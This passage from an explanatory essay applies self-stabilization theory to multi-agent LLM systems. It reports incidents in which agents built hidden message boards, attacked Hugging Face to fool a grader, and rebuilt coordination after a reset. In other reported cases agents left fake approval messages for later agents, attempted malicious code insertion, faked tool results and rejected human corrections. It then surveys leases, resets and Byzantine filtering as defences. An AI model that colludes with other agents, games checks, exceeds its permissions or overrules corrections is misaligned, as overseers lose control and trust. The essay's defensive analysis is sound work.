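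On July 8, agents twice started communicating again through other features of the same service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which they conducted for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Some agents had a board by the afternoon. About five hours later, an agent that did not know about it started what became the main board, asking for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Three hours after that board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

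The attack grew out of a shared mistake. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they did not simply submit them because they believed a grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the supposed grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked.

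On the morning of July 11, an agent reported a first success against Hugging Face and another confirmed it. Participation then rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90%. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. This resembles the contagion that Vaid measured, but here there was no comparison group of agents working alone. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so.

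The board was only partly decentralized. The agent that started it handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This successor sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

Agents also invented rules for sharing files and equipment. An agent could own a file, and others could post HOLD or VETO to block a step. In one case, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A second agent had a copy, but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to the file. It checked how long agents had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and agreed to leave the restored file alone. Engineers use a similar rule in ordinary software,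 where a lock expires if its holder stops responding.

These rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when none replied. Another found that someone had overwritten its code despite a HOLD. On July 13, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action that nobody wanted. The agents responded by introducing cryptographic signatures, and at least 19 posted keys for checking their messages. At least one agent then followed a signed instruction without checking the signature.

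Several times, the board outlasted the agents that used it. When some agents' working environments reset during the test, the agents returned to an earlier state but their messages remained. One agent found messages of its own that it had no memory of sending. Early on July 12, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. But a later group of agents found the board again and adopted the signatures. On July 19, agents running a different model used material that earlier agents had left on the service to regain administrator access.

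### What the reset left in place

OpenAI wanted the agents to work separately. If a configuration is legitimate when no agents are communicating with each other, erasing the messages brought the group close to the legitimate set, but the group moved away again within two days of the switch. The same events look like recovery if legitimacy instead requires the agents to communicate through the board. The erasure is then a transient fault, and the agents restored the communication it had destroyed.

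After a disturbance, a group may return to the state its operator wanted to end, so recovery is not in itself a safety property. An operator who only tests whether a group resumes its earlier behaviour after a disturbance would count the return of the board as a success.

The events do not prove strict convergence, which must hold from every starting configuration. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never joined the board. But the reset left in place several conditions that had led agents to look for one another, including the tasks. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly fifty times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join.

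A rival explanation is that the agents had learned this behaviour, so the reset could not remove it. OpenAI reports that the model behind most of the activity had trained during the period of the first board. A later review found that some models had learned to use improvised channels during training, which then reinforced the habit. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. If this explanation is right, the reset erased the messages but not what the model had learned from exchanging them. The program itself would have changed, and self-stabilization proofs assume that it does not.

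About 95% of the agents in the attack ran this model, which fits the rival explanation. But OpenAI has not published how many agents of each model it launched, so the figure doesn't show how likely agents running this model were to take part. The agents changed their method in July, so they were not just repeating a memorized trick, although a learned habit of looking for other agents could carry over to a new method. However, the first agent to leave a note in May had no board to learn from. OpenAI believes that the behaviour began as a generalization from training with an official collaboration tool, so the tendency may be older than the board.

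A better test would be to run a version of the model from before May, if one still exists, on the same tasks and see whether a board appears. Wijk and colleagues could not run the model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Their investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

Both explanations can be true, and a learned habit is probably part of why the board returned so quickly. Erasing the messages addresses neither cause. If the cause was learning, a reset has to include the model's weights. If it was the situation, the operator has to remove the impossible tasks and close the channels between agents, including those that nobody designed as channels.

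Anderson suggests that repeated purges may also select for more covert and persistent groups. The July reset is weak evidence for this because it erased every message and so did not favour one group of agents over another.

### Traces that later agents find

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded a smaller case in the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with seven models, which AISI had deliberately given internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to win the maintainer's approval. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

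One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical paper that includes a fake message telling the next AI agent that the project had approved the code change.

AISI ran its agents on isolated virtual machines, but the agents' messages and accounts were on a public website and remained there when a new run started. In self-stabilization, these traces are part of the system's configuration because they affect what the next agent does. A reset that leaves them in place therefore does not return the system to its initial state. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, which also weakens the view that the coordination at OpenAI came only from OpenAI's training.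 However, Anderson notes that Anthropic probably trains its models to work with other agents in similar ways.

### Groups that overrule a correction

Agents can also preserve mistakes in records that their operators meant them to keep. The AI Village, a public project, began with four agents and now has 27, which work eight hours a day on goals such as raising money for charity. They share a group chat and documents, and each agent keeps a memory file, which it shortens when the file gets too long. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how this shortening tends to keep conclusions but drop the doubts attached to them. An agent may later read that it checked something, but not how well.

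In one incident, the agents became convinced that a document existed and spent a day searching for it. When humans told them that it did not exist, they took the correction as an attempt to deceive them. They treated the logs of their search as evidence that there had been something to find. One agent later wrote a history that made the correction part of the false account and praised the group for trusting its collective experience over official statements.

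Similarly, in a game where agents voted out suspected saboteurs, they expelled one agent after it had a technical failure. An administrator explained the next day that the failure was real, and the agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand. One of them recorded in its memory that the expelled agent had falsely claimed technical problems.

Errors in records can also grow over time. The agents offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, and received a polite and probably automated refusal. They recorded the refusal as a sign that the tool was useful, and mentioned this in messages to other organizations. By the end of the campaign, they were claiming that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. As with the book prices, each version built on the last, and nothing in the process corrected the claim.

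Plans grew in the same way. When the agents had access to a service for hiring humans to do physical tasks, one proposed a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the agents had added time capsules around the world, environmental sensors and a schedule covering 24 time zones, while praising one another's ideas. Agents can also stop too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes before the end of its session. The organizers eventually added an automatic reminder for idle agents.

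The Village is a field site without control groups, and Kozobarich selected these episodes from a long record. The episodes show that a human correction can fail to restore a group, but not how often this happens. Kozobarich writes that the agents usually accept corrections, and that trouble arises when a correction contradicts the group's recorded history.

### What incident records leave out

Incident records rarely include the number of groups that could have failed in the same way but did not. About 1,200 agents joined OpenAI's main board, but OpenAI has withheld the exact number launched. The 1,200 would be 6% of 20,000 agents or 2% of 60,000. Wijk and colleagues based their final analysis mainly on transcripts of agents that had used the board, so they could not compare these agents with those that never found it.

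AISI published the number of runs, but coordination between runs makes it hard to calculate a rate of unauthorized actions. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved such actions, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, nine of 43 would suggest a true rate between 10% and 35%. But most of the actions belonged to one line of activity, and some agents used what others had left behind, so the nine runs may be closer to a single event than to nine separate ones.

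The causes are also uncertain, because each incident happened only once and several conditions were present together. In AISI's test, a mistake in the instructions made some agents believe that the task had no permitted solution. This could explain why they broke the rules, but other agents broke them even with the instructions they needed. Nobody has publicly explained why so many agents at OpenAI stopped on July 12, and the drop in activity that followed cannot show whether activity on the board would have declined anyway. Both organizations had also switched off safeguards for their tests, so neither incident shows how likely such behaviour is in ordinary use.

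The independent investigators spent six days at OpenAI and agreed with the company on seven questions to answer. OpenAI set the period they could cover and could remove any non-public information from what they published. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, an online posting of the findings, praised their work but criticized OpenAI's terms, and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has.

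The investigators received their data in stages. The first set of about 285 transcripts contained only around 30% of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300 contained a little over 90% of the activity on the board, but roughly 7% of these transcripts included tool results that agents had faked as experiments. Because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators warn that this may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

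The dates, the approximate number of messages and the return of the board are better supported than the accounts of why agents acted. OpenAI's technical report confirms the sequence of events, and the messages survive. The accounts of the agents' motives depend much more on how the analysis agents interpreted the transcripts.

Nobody knows how many cases have gone unreported. In May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the first board, but their use of it became public only through the investigation of the July attack. Hugging Face disclosed that attack on July 16, and OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible until July 20, after a separate alert. Agents that coordinate without overloading a service or breaking into another company may not set off any alarm. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

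## Designs that put the guarantee in ordinary software around the agents

Even if designers cannot prove anything useful about a language model, they can still prove something about the coordination layer, the ordinary software around the agents. This software passes them files, messages and permissions, and handles membership, routing, locks, records and resets. Its code is fixed and engineers can write down its set of legitimate states, so the theorems about fixed programs apply to it. The agents count as unreliable components in its environment, so the proof must hold for any requests they make, in any order.

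For this to work, agents must be able to change the layer's records only through requests it accepts, and must have no other way to do what it controls. The agents that turned OpenAI's package service into a message board had found such a way.

Some designs instead rely on the language model, their least understood component, for recovery. Du and Chan describe systems in which a model resolves deadlocks among robots after conventional coordination has stalled.

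### A lock that expires

Suppose several agents edit the same file, and a lock service gives one of them at a time the right to write. The right is a lease, meaning that it runs out after a set time. The service and the file store follow four rules:

- The record for each file has room for one holder and the time that the holder has left.
- Every second, the service lowers the remaining time by one second. If it finds more than T in the record, it cuts the time to T.
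- The service grants a lease only when the previous one has expired or the holder has given it back. A holder that wants more time has to ask again like everyone else.
- The file store rejects every write that does not come from the current holder.

Let T be 60 seconds, and suppose a fault leaves a record in which agent 7, which crashed last week, holds the file for the next ten years. The service cuts this to 60 seconds, and a minute later it can give the file to another agent. A convergence proof needs a quantity that keeps falling, and here that quantity is the time remaining on the lease. After T, no false record from the fault remains, whatever the agents did in the meantime, so T is the stabilization time. The service has to apply the cap at every check, because a cap applied only when it grants a lease would miss the ten-year entry, which it never granted.

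A false holder can still write during those 60 seconds, but ordinary software can limit the damage. If the lock protects a payment account and the service allows one payment of at most $100 every ten seconds, a false holder can spend at most $600 before its lease runs out. This limit depends on checks on each action as well as on convergence.

If the lease length T is long, recovery is delayed when the holder crashes, but if it is short, the lease expires before a slow agent has finished. In tests of the Aegean protocol, one model took 371 seconds for a single round, so a 60-second lease would have expired long before it replied. Its late write might then arrive while another agent holds the lease on the file.

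Engineers often prevent this with a fencing token, a number that goes up with every new lease. The file store keeps the highest number it has received and rejects writes that carry a lower one. A fault can corrupt that stored number too. If it changes the number from 42 to a billion, the store rejects every valid write until the lock service reads the store's number and issues a higher one.

The design needs both agreement on who holds each lock and storage that rejects writes from agents without it. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that has leases and fencing tokens, but ordinary writes to storage do not check them. An agent without the lock can therefore still write, even though the machines come to agree on who holds it.

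An enforced lock limits how many agents may write but does not restrict what the holder writes. *S-Bus* (2026) reports an experiment with a coordination layer that accepts a change only if it is submitted under the current version number. In 499 runs, one of four agents stopped reading the shared record after its fifth step but kept submitting changes under the current number. The layer accepted these changes because it cannot detect which text a model is reasoning from.

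The out-of-date agents did less harm than expected. The experiment's judge found corrupted work in 29.1% of runs with out-of-date agents, compared with 40.6% of runs in which every agent had fresh information. All four agents were changing the same record, and those that had read the same current version proposed overlapping fixes to the same step. This shows that agents with perfectly consistent records can still spoil one another's work, though it is weak evidence that old information is harmless in general.

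A software layer can at least limit how old an agent's information gets. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes a protocol that limits how many reasoning steps any agent can take with an out-of-date copy of a shared document. This limit does not cover whether the model then uses the new copy.

### Restarting and resetting

Engineers have long run software that they could not fully verify. *A self-stabilizing autonomic recoverer for eventual Byzantine software* (2008), by Brukman, Dolev and Kolodner, assumes that a program behaves correctly for some time after it starts from a known state, but eventually becomes Byzantine. It makes this assumption because manufacturers test their software, but only for limited periods. A monitor checks the running program against conditions the designer has written, and restarts the program when a condition fails. Since the monitor could also fail, a small self-stabilizing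 process in the core of the operating system guarantees that the monitor exists and works.

The assumption fits language-model agents fairly well, because a new agent starts with a short and known context. Suppose an agent works properly for 100 steps after each restart, the monitor needs ten steps to detect a problem, and the restart takes five. The agent then works properly for 100 of every 115 steps, or 87% of the time. If 100 steps were a guaranteed minimum, restarting after 90 would prevent the bad behaviour. No such minimum is known for language models, and some agents in Vaid's experiments cheated on their first problem.

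Shmuel Katz and Kenneth Perry developed a more general method, which turns almost any distributed program into a self-stabilizing one. As Cournier, Devismes and Villain explain in *From Self- to Snap- Stabilization*, an added program regularly takes a snapshot of the whole system and tests whether it satisfies a condition that describes normal configurations. This detects a system that is stuck or looping without making progress. However, they note that the condition is generally hard to write down, and that the number of snapshots is not bounded in terms of the number of steps in the original program.

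For a group of agents, software can test such a condition on the layer's own records, for example by checking who owns each file. It cannot test in the same way whether the agents' notes are true, so Katz and Perry's method covers the layer but not the agents' contexts.

When a test fails, the system must reset every machine. Commonly, one machine broadcasts an order to abort. Each of the others stops its program, restores its variables to their starting values and sends back an acknowledgement. The first machine restarts the program once it has received all the acknowledgements. The version that Cournier and colleagues use works from any configuration and under any scheduler. With N machines, a complete wave of broadcast and acknowledgement takes at most 15N−3 rounds, or 297 for 20 machines.

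Speed is a good reason to keep language models out of the reset. 297 rounds would take about three seconds if ordinary software ran each one in a hundredth of a second, but about half an hour if each round had to wait six seconds for a model's reply.

The machines that run the layer may be faulty. Daliot and Dolev, in *Self-Stabilization of Byzantine Protocols*, let the machines agree on a snapshot, check whether it is legitimate and reset together if it is not, even when some machines are permanently Byzantine. Duvignau, Raynal and Schiller (2024), in *Self-stabilizing Byzantine Multivalued Consensus*, also tolerate both transient faults and Byzantine machines, in a program for agreeing on one of several values. A lock service built on such methods need not depend on a single machine, although the usual limits on the number of Byzantine machines still apply.

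### Programs that stabilize by construction

A designer can use a programming language in which only self-stabilizing programs can be written, instead of adding recovery to a finished program. *Engineering Resilient Collective Adaptive Systems by Self-Stabilisation* (Viroli, Audrito and colleagues, 2017) defines such a language for large networks of devices. In each round, a device reads its sensors and its neighbours' latest values, computes a new value, and sends it out.

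They begin with three ways a program can fail to stabilize. It can oscillate, like a device that keeps replacing its value x with 1−x and alternates between 0 and 1. It can diverge, like devices that keep setting their values to one less than the smallest neighbouring value. Or it can preserve old state. Suppose each device reports the largest number among its own reading and its neighbours' reports, and one sensor briefly reads 90 before returning to 20. Once two neighbouring devices both report 90, each keeps receiving it from the other, and the false maximum never disappears. Two agents that cite each other's notes can preserve a false claim in the same way.

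The language allows three patterns of repeated computation that rule these failures out. In the first, values must move steadily closer to a stable target. In the second, each device accepts values only from neighbours with a lower rank, so no value can return to the device that sent it. In the third, every link increases the values that cross it and each device keeps the smallest value it receives, which is how devices count their distance from a source. Designers can combine these patterns freely. Viroli and colleagues prove that every program in this part of the language settles into a single final state from any starting configuration, provided the network and the sensor readings stop changing and every device keeps taking turns.

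One of the ready-made building blocks is a memory with a time limit, which works much like the lease. It lowers the remaining time every round and caps it at the initial amount, so any larger value disappears at once. A designer can also replace a block with a faster one that produces the same final result, and the proof for the whole program still holds.

If a language-model agent supplies one of the readings, the theorem treats its answer as a fixed input. The network then converges to the correct result for that answer, even if the answer is wrong. If the model gives a different answer each time the software queries it, the inputs never stop changing and the guarantee doesn't apply. Storing each answer for a set time would restore the guarantee for that period. The theorem also excludes programs that approach their result without reaching it, such as some averaging methods.

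### Filtering what other agents write

Other designs use the agents' own judgment to filter bad content, within a procedure that software controls. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, propose one called Self-Anchored Consensus, in which agents answer a question and then revise their answers over several rounds. In each round:

1. Every agent sends its answer to its neighbours.
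2. It scores each answer it receives between 0 and 1, and does the same for its own.
3. It discards the F lowest-scoring answers, but only if they score below its own.
4. It revises its answer with the help of the rest.

F is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that the designer expects any agent to have. For example, if F is 1 and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, it discards the one it scored 0.2. Because the receiving agent scores the answers, a Byzantine agent gains nothing by declaring itself certain.

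Lee and colleagues prove that a reliable agent using this filter keeps only answers that it scores at least as high as its lowest-scored answer from a reliable agent. A lower-scoring answer could survive only if F+1 of the agent's neighbours scored below every reliable agent, but at most F of its neighbours are Byzantine. They also prove that the filter never cuts the network into isolated parts if the network is dense enough that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F+1 neighbours outside that group.

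Both results concern scores, which may be wrong. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an agent confident in a mistake can rate correct answers below its own, discard them and stay wrong. The proof therefore does not show that the agents converge on the correct answer, or even on the same one. Because the method does not guarantee agreement, it can be run with three Byzantine agents out of seven, more than the one-third limit for guaranteed agreement allows.

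In one test, four GPT-5.6-sol agents that could solve every problem in a mathematics competition worked with three adversarial agents. Their accuracy fell from 100% to 93%, compared with a fall to 10% under an older method that relies on each agent's stated confidence. Any of the four would have stayed at 100% by ignoring all the other agents. Exchange between agents is more useful when some honest agents are weak. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, with one adversary among seven agents, the weaker honest agents improved from 42–44% to 55–60%, and the stronger ones gained about three points. The adversaries always repeated a weak model's answers and claimed complete confidence. An attacker that wrote persuasive false arguments would be a harder test.

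### MeshHeal

Self-Anchored Consensus keeps no memory between questions, so an agent whose work has deteriorated can do damage on each new question. MeshHeal, by Chen and colleagues, adds a memory so that it can detect such gray failures over time.

Each agent has a controller, ordinary software that passes on tasks and tracks whether the agent is normal, watched or isolated. When an agent produces a piece of work, a normal neighbour with the same ability scores it three times between 0 and 1, and the controller takes the middle score. If that score is 0.40 or less, if the three scores differ widely, or if the agent is already watched, two reviewers form a committee. They judge the work separately, read each other's reasons and judge it again. If their average score is 0.40 or less, they write a replacement.

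The test for differing scores hardly ever applies, because it requires a standard deviation of at least 0.55, and the standard deviation of three scores between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.58. Unless the middle score is already low, the test applies only when one score is almost 0 and the other two are almost 1.

A second, slower process checks whether an agent is persistently worse than its neighbours. The controller measures how far each of the agent's scores falls short of the recent average of normal neighbours on the same kind of work, and averages the last eight shortfalls. It then subtracts the median shortfall of the normal neighbours and divides by a measure of how much their shortfalls vary, with a minimum of 0.10. If the result is 1.2 or more, the controller puts the agent under watch. If it is 2 or more twice in a row, the controller isolates the agent, which then only relays messages.

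In an audit, healthy agents scored 0.89 on average and degraded ones 0.08. Suppose an agent with seven ordinary scores starts to produce degraded work while its neighbours' scores hardly vary. The first bad score raises its average shortfall to 0.81/8, or about 0.10. This gives a result of 1.0, which has no consequence. The second bad score gives 2.0 and puts the agent under watch, and the third gives 3.0 and isolates it.

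An isolated agent produces no ordinary work, so the system would have no way to detect the agent's recovery. After ten tasks, a neighbour may therefore send it a recovery probe, which is a real piece of work that a committee always reviews. If the result drops below 2, the agent goes back under watch, and if it later drops below 1.2, the agent becomes normal again.

Chen and colleagues tested this with six agents on reasoning, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Halfway through, they replaced the model behind two of the agents with a much smaller one.

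| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens per task after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | 83.1% | 83.9% | 51,000 |
| Symphony: three parallel plans and a vote | 82.7% | 80.7% | 115,000 |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | 82.2% | 74.6% | 178,000 |
| RAPS: routing by reputation | 80.0% | 65.3% | 48,000 |
| AgentNet: routing by past results | 72.9% | 55.7% | 43,000 |
| AutoGen: one manager delegates | 78.7% | 42.4% | 15,000 |

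AutoGen did so badly partly because its manager was one of the two degraded agents. The lead over Symphony also depends on the models. With Llama-3.3-70B as the healthy model and a much smaller Llama as the degraded one, Symphony led 78.6% to 78.2% but used almost twice as many tokens.

A further experiment measured closure and recovery over 630 mathematics problems, with two agents that degraded and recovered at different times. MeshHeal isolated them after 8 and 12 tasks on average. In all five runs, both agents then stayed isolated, apart from the probes, until they recovered. They took about 45 tasks to return to normal. In one run, an agent waited 51 tasks and spent 43 of them in isolation, where it could show its recovery only through occasional probes.

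These results are measurements, and five successes in five runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 45% at the 95% confidence level. The only proven convergence result is for routing distances, and it assumes a fixed network and reliable updates. No theorem shows that MeshHeal will isolate a degraded agent or spare a healthy one.

The measured results also rest on several assumptions:

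- Every controller works correctly, even when the model behind its agent does not. An agent's own controller records whether the agent is isolated.
- An agent's health does not change in the middle of a task.
- Every agent has a normal neighbour with the right abilities to review its work.
- A healthy agent with each required ability is within four links.
- Neighbours that count as normal really are working normally. If a bad update lowers all scores from 0.9 to 0.5, nobody falls short of anybody else and the detector finds nothing.

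MeshHeal isolated every degraded agent in networks of 96, 288 and 576 agents, where a third of the agents had degraded. In the largest network, it needed fewer than 1% of all possible links. But Chen and colleagues built the sparse networks so that every agent had a suitable reviewer and a short route to healthy agents. The results therefore show that the method can work at this scale when its assumptions hold.

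MeshHeal also does not converge from every configuration. If a fault marks all the agents as isolated, none of them ever returns under the published rules, because only an agent that is not isolated can send a recovery probe. A time limit on isolation, like the cap on a lease, would fix this, but it would also regularly let degraded agents back in.

*Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) puts a similar control loop around each agent and adds an anomaly detector that imitates the immune system. It too supports its design with experiments, and reports better recovery than existing systems.

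### Giving the original task back

Reviewers and replacements help only if the correct information still exists. In the experiment by Bu and colleagues, agents working in sequence recovered much of the performance lost to a planted error when they could read the original problem. A coordination layer can guarantee this access by keeping the task in a record that no agent can edit and attaching it to each handoff.

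Accuracy after an error depends on which agent is shown the problem again. With Qwen3-14B, showing it only to the agent directly after the error raised accuracy from 37% to 76% of its fault-free level. This added about 60 tokens to a run of roughly 900. Showing the problem to the later agents as well brought no further gain. Passing on all earlier agents' outputs instead is a poor substitute, because those outputs include the error.

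An added inspector needs to see the original problem too. After a fault, accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher with an inspector that could see the problem than with one that could not. When there was no fault, an inspector that could not see the problem lowered accuracy by 19 points on one model and 13 on another. A safety check can therefore push a fault-free group out of the legitimate set.

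Using fewer agents may work better than any of these repairs. Even without a fault, the four-agent sequence was less accurate than a single call to the same model for three of the four models tested, for example 57% against 83% with Qwen3-14B. A three-agent version roughly matched the single call, but after the fault it kept only 4% to 23% of its accuracy unless the later agents could see the original task. These results all come from arithmetic problems with one error at the first step. If the first agent instead took a measurement, the original task would not contain the lost value, so the layer would also have to store the measurement.

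### What a reset has to erase

A reset can restore a group only if it covers everything that influences what the agents do next. Replacing the agents' contexts is the easiest part and often helps. In Vaid's experiments, it removed most of a cheating habit that agents had copied. But OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board two days after a reset that erased the messages but left the tasks and the model unchanged.

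An error in a shared file can survive a reset of the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a shared file that misled agents in the AI Village. One agent had invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, and new agents with empty contexts would have found the same file.

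Reid and colleagues recommend labelling shared files with their origin, which would have shown that this one had no source. They also recommend checking facts regularly against an outside source, using fixed formats for handoffs, and saving checkpoints so that operators can return agents to the last known good state. A checkpoint helps only if someone saved it before the fault and can tell that it is good, whereas a self-stabilizing program needs no such record. Operators also have to restore all parts of the system to the same moment. If they return the agents to Monday's state but leave the files at Tuesday's, the agents may repeat payments that are missing from their restored memory.

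Reid and colleagues warn that agents may keep running after an operator stops the supervising agent that started them. Leases can solve this problem too, if every agent has to renew its permission to run and the layer stops any agent that doesn't. Permissions can also change during a long task, so Reid and colleagues want the system to recheck authorization at every sensitive action.

A designer could prove more about some of the recommended controls than others. Software can enforce a permission check, a fixed format or a label of origin on every action. Asking a model to flag implausible outputs or adding an agent that argues against the majority may make errors less likely, but neither supports a guarantee.

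Some controls can work against recovery. To prevent false agreement, Reid and colleagues suggest cutting or summarizing the history that agents read. Cutting old text removes an error along with everything else, but a summary may keep the error and drop the doubts about it, as happened with the memory files in the AI Village.

A full reset also requires someone with control over all the parts. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems run by one organization, systems shared by several organizations under common rules, and open environments with no central authority. In the first case, the operator can clear every context, file and permission. When agents from several companies work together, each company can reset only its own agents, and the others may still hold the false record and send it back. On the open internet, messages and accounts can remain on sites that none of the agents'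 operators controls.
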